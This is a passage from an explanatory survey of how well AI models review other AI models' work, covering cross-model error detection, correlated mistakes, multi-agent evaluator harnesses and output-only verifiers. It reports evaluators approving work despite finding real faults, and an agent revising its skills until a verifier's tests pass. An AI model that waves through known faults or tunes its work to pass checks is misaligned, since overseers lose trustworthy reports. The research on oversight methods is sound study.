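Changing the model changed which errors the reviews found. In the first run, Claude reviewed each piece once in a fresh session and found 56 of the 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 reviewed each piece once and found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude found only 64, or 42.7%, a statistically significant difference.

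The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two different models. GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors in one round of reviews as Claude found in two. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, on the 29 pieces where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That gap of 4 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with the mixed pair doing anywhere from 2 points worse to 10 points better.

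The two models also missed many of the same errors. If their successes had been independent, both would have found about 24 of the same errors, and together they would have found 96 instead of 85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only two errors. The 56.7% may also overestimate typical performance, because it was the best result among the mixed pairs from different runs, which ranged from 44.7% to 56.7%. When Song repeated the comparison on published results from older models, replacing one of two same-model reviews with an outside review raised recall by a negligible 0.5 points.

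When both reviewers saw only the work, Claude had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 29.8%) but a lower one on documents (24.5% against 40.7%). Song did not test these differences for significance.

An outside model can also reject correct work because of gaps in its own knowledge. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to such gaps. In most of these cases, the reviewer said a real feature or tool didn't exist, much as DeepSeek had insisted that the current release of a GitHub action didn't exist. A team that automatically applied every correction from an outside reviewer would introduce some of these mistakes into working code.

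The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the same session. But the same small model can help with an easier job. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose among five attempts that the much stronger GPT-5.5 made at each command-line task in Terminal-Bench. Flash compared the attempts in pairs and scored them on a 20-step scale. The system averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability Flash gave each one, which avoided most ties. It repeated the scoring eight times for each of three criteria.

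GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the tasks in a single attempt. Using Flash to choose between attempts raised this to 86.5%, and a perfect choice between them would have given 92.1%. Comparing two attempts may require less knowledge than finding a fault in one, because the differences between them show where to look. Repeating the evaluation helped less and less, which Kwok and colleagues attribute partly to Flash repeating its misjudgments on harder examples.

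One of their cases also shows that hiding too much from a reviewer can remove useful evidence. Two attempts had each made a slow database query faster. One agent had compared its query's results with those of the original query on the real database. The other had built a new database and never made that comparison, and its attempt failed. Flash read the full records and ranked the correct attempt higher in 77 of 100 evaluations. A reviewer who saw only the two finished queries would not have known that only one agent had made the comparison.

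### Mistakes that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. On four-option questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, mostly with ten options and answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

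Two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, but also if both were accurate, even when they came from different companies. A team that replaces both its writer and its reviewer with stronger models should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but both models may make a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain. Kim and colleagues also had models grade others by comparing answers with their own. The graders overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake.

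For review, the most useful quantity is how often both models accept something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for it. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

A few invented cases show how much each part matters.

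| First model accepts | Second model accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of false claims | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

In this example, replacing the second model with a more accurate one helps more than replacing it with a less similar one.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading the models' judgments with classifiers trained on their internal activations. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they shared a family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Choosing a reviewer from another family therefore made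 the two models' errors less similar, but made little difference to how many false claims both accepted.

A team can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error. In the models' written answers, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. The method can't detect the rest, in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. For example, two models that are both wrongly sure that scandate puts the day first will also both deny that it puts the month first.

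Larger panels have the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for correlated votes, the nine counted as about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a panel of 15 models also did worse than its best member, with the majority right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%.

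When every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of language models predicted fewer than half as many shared failures. Faulty answer keys could account for some of the 17, since they would make every model look wrong. Either way, a team can't work out how often all its models will fail together just by comparing them two at a time.

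These tests all used fixed questions or claims, and the correlations depend on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), for example, the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. None of these figures directly measures how likely a reviewer is to miss another agent's bug.

### Programs written independently

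Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers proposed having several teams write the same program independently and using the majority result. If the programs failed independently, the majority would rarely be wrong.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment. Working from the same specification without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, mostly because several programmers had made similar mistakes in the geometry.

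Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents from five systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed an initial test. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two of those 48 programs failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115 inputs. Many of the faulty programs contained the same error. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

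Voting still helped. Across every possible group of three programs, failures averaged 131, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of that drop came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs; the other 47 averaged 173 failures. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of their members shared the geometric error. A second or third program protects well against a mistake that only one of them makes, but hardly at all against one that most of them make.

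### A reviewer that can use the product

A reviewer is less dependent on what it already knows if it can gather evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that divides the building of an application among three agents:

1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. It leaves out technical detail, because an error there would affect everything built on it.
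2. A generator proposes what to build next and how to test it. An evaluator reviews the proposal, and they revise it until they agree.
3. The generator writes the code.
4. The evaluator operates the running application through a browser. It clicks through the pages as a user would, and tests the server's responses and the contents of the database.
5. If the work falls below the threshold on any criterion, the evaluator sends back a list of faults and the generator tries again.

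In one trial, Anthropic asked agents to build a program for making simple video games. A single agent produced a program that looked about right at first, but its layout wasted space and the game didn't respond to the player's input. The three-agent harness produced a game that people could play, at more than 20 times the cost. The trial doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because it compared one run of each and the harness also planned more features and divided the work into stages.

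The evaluator's reports are better evidence of its value. In a later run with Claude Opus 4.6, which took about four hours and cost $124, the agents built a music editor. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything. A reviewer could find these faults by using the editor, even if it knew no more than the generator. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator couldn't judge how the music sounded.

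Using a separate agent didn't make the review strict. In early runs, the evaluator often found a real fault, decided that it wasn't serious and approved the work anyway. This gap between finding faults and rating them may explain why Song's results differ from those of Khullar and colleagues. An Anthropic engineer read the evaluator's logs for verdicts that differed from a human judgment, rewrote the instructions, and repeated this several times before the grades seemed reasonable. Anthropic found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. But the improvement depended on outside evidence, because a person had to recognise which verdicts were wrong.

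The evaluator can also miss a fault if it and the generator misunderstand the request in the same way, because it tests for what the two agreed in advance would count as finished. In the page-range example, they could agree that "3-5" should give pages 3 and 4. The evaluator would then see those two pages and report no fault, however much it clicked.

A reviewer's value changes as models improve. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic reduced the evaluator's work to a single stage at the end, and found it unnecessary for tasks the generator could already do reliably but still useful for tasks at the limit of the generator's ability. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later made the broader point that a harness's assumptions about what a model can't do go out of date. Its example is a harness that restarted agents with an empty context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when its context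 was nearly full. Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the restarts became "dead weight". For both restarts and reviewers, the remedy is to remove one part of the harness at a time and check whether the results get worse.

### A reviewer that sees the output but not the reasoning

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) hides the writer's reasoning from the reviewer but lets the reviewer examine the results. An agent writes its own skills (instruction files) for a task and uses them to produce output. A verifier then tests the output in a new session, where it can read the output files but receives none of the agent's conversation, reasoning or code. It calculates the expected values itself from the task's input files, or takes them from reference facts found by a separate web search. If any test fails, the agent revises the skills and tries again, usually up to three times.

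The researchers tested the parts of the system on a set of social-reasoning tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skills at all | 81.6% |
| Skills written without web research or a verifier | 74.5% |
| Skills with web research only | 80.6% |
| Skills with a verifier only | 80.8% |
| Skills with both | 82.7% |

Adding the verifier to otherwise unaided skills raised the score by 6.3 points, but mostly by undoing the harm those skills had caused. The full system scored only 1.1 points higher than an agent with no skills. The full system helped much more on SkillsBench, a collection of specialised tasks, where it raised the score from 25.5% to 43.6%, but the researchers did not test the verifier separately there. They also never compared the verifier with one that could read the agent's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding the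 reasoning made a difference.

Passing the verifier was weak evidence that the work was correct. On 84 tasks, the verifier passed 80.5% of the work that succeeded on hidden official tests, but also 58.1% of the work that failed them. A pass therefore raised the probability of success only from 49% to 57%. Of the 25 pieces of work that the verifier wrongly passed, 12 were mostly right and failed on a few details. Two were entirely wrong, and the verifier apparently lacked the specialised knowledge to write a useful test for them.

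On a sample of 15 tasks, the verifier's tests covered 89% of the official tests' purposes, according to a model that compared them. But a test can check the right thing and still expect the wrong answer. The agent also revised its skills until the verifier's tests passed or it ran out of attempts, so passing them would be less informative than passing tests it had never tried to satisfy.

Further revision seems to make this worse. In the social-reasoning tasks, the average score was highest with a limit of three rounds, at 82.7%, then fell to 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten, below the score without any skills. Yan and colleagues suggest that the agent was fitting its skills too closely to the verifier's feedback. The verifier had no access to the agent's reasoning, but the agent received its reports each round, so later revisions depended increasingly on the verifier's earlier feedback.
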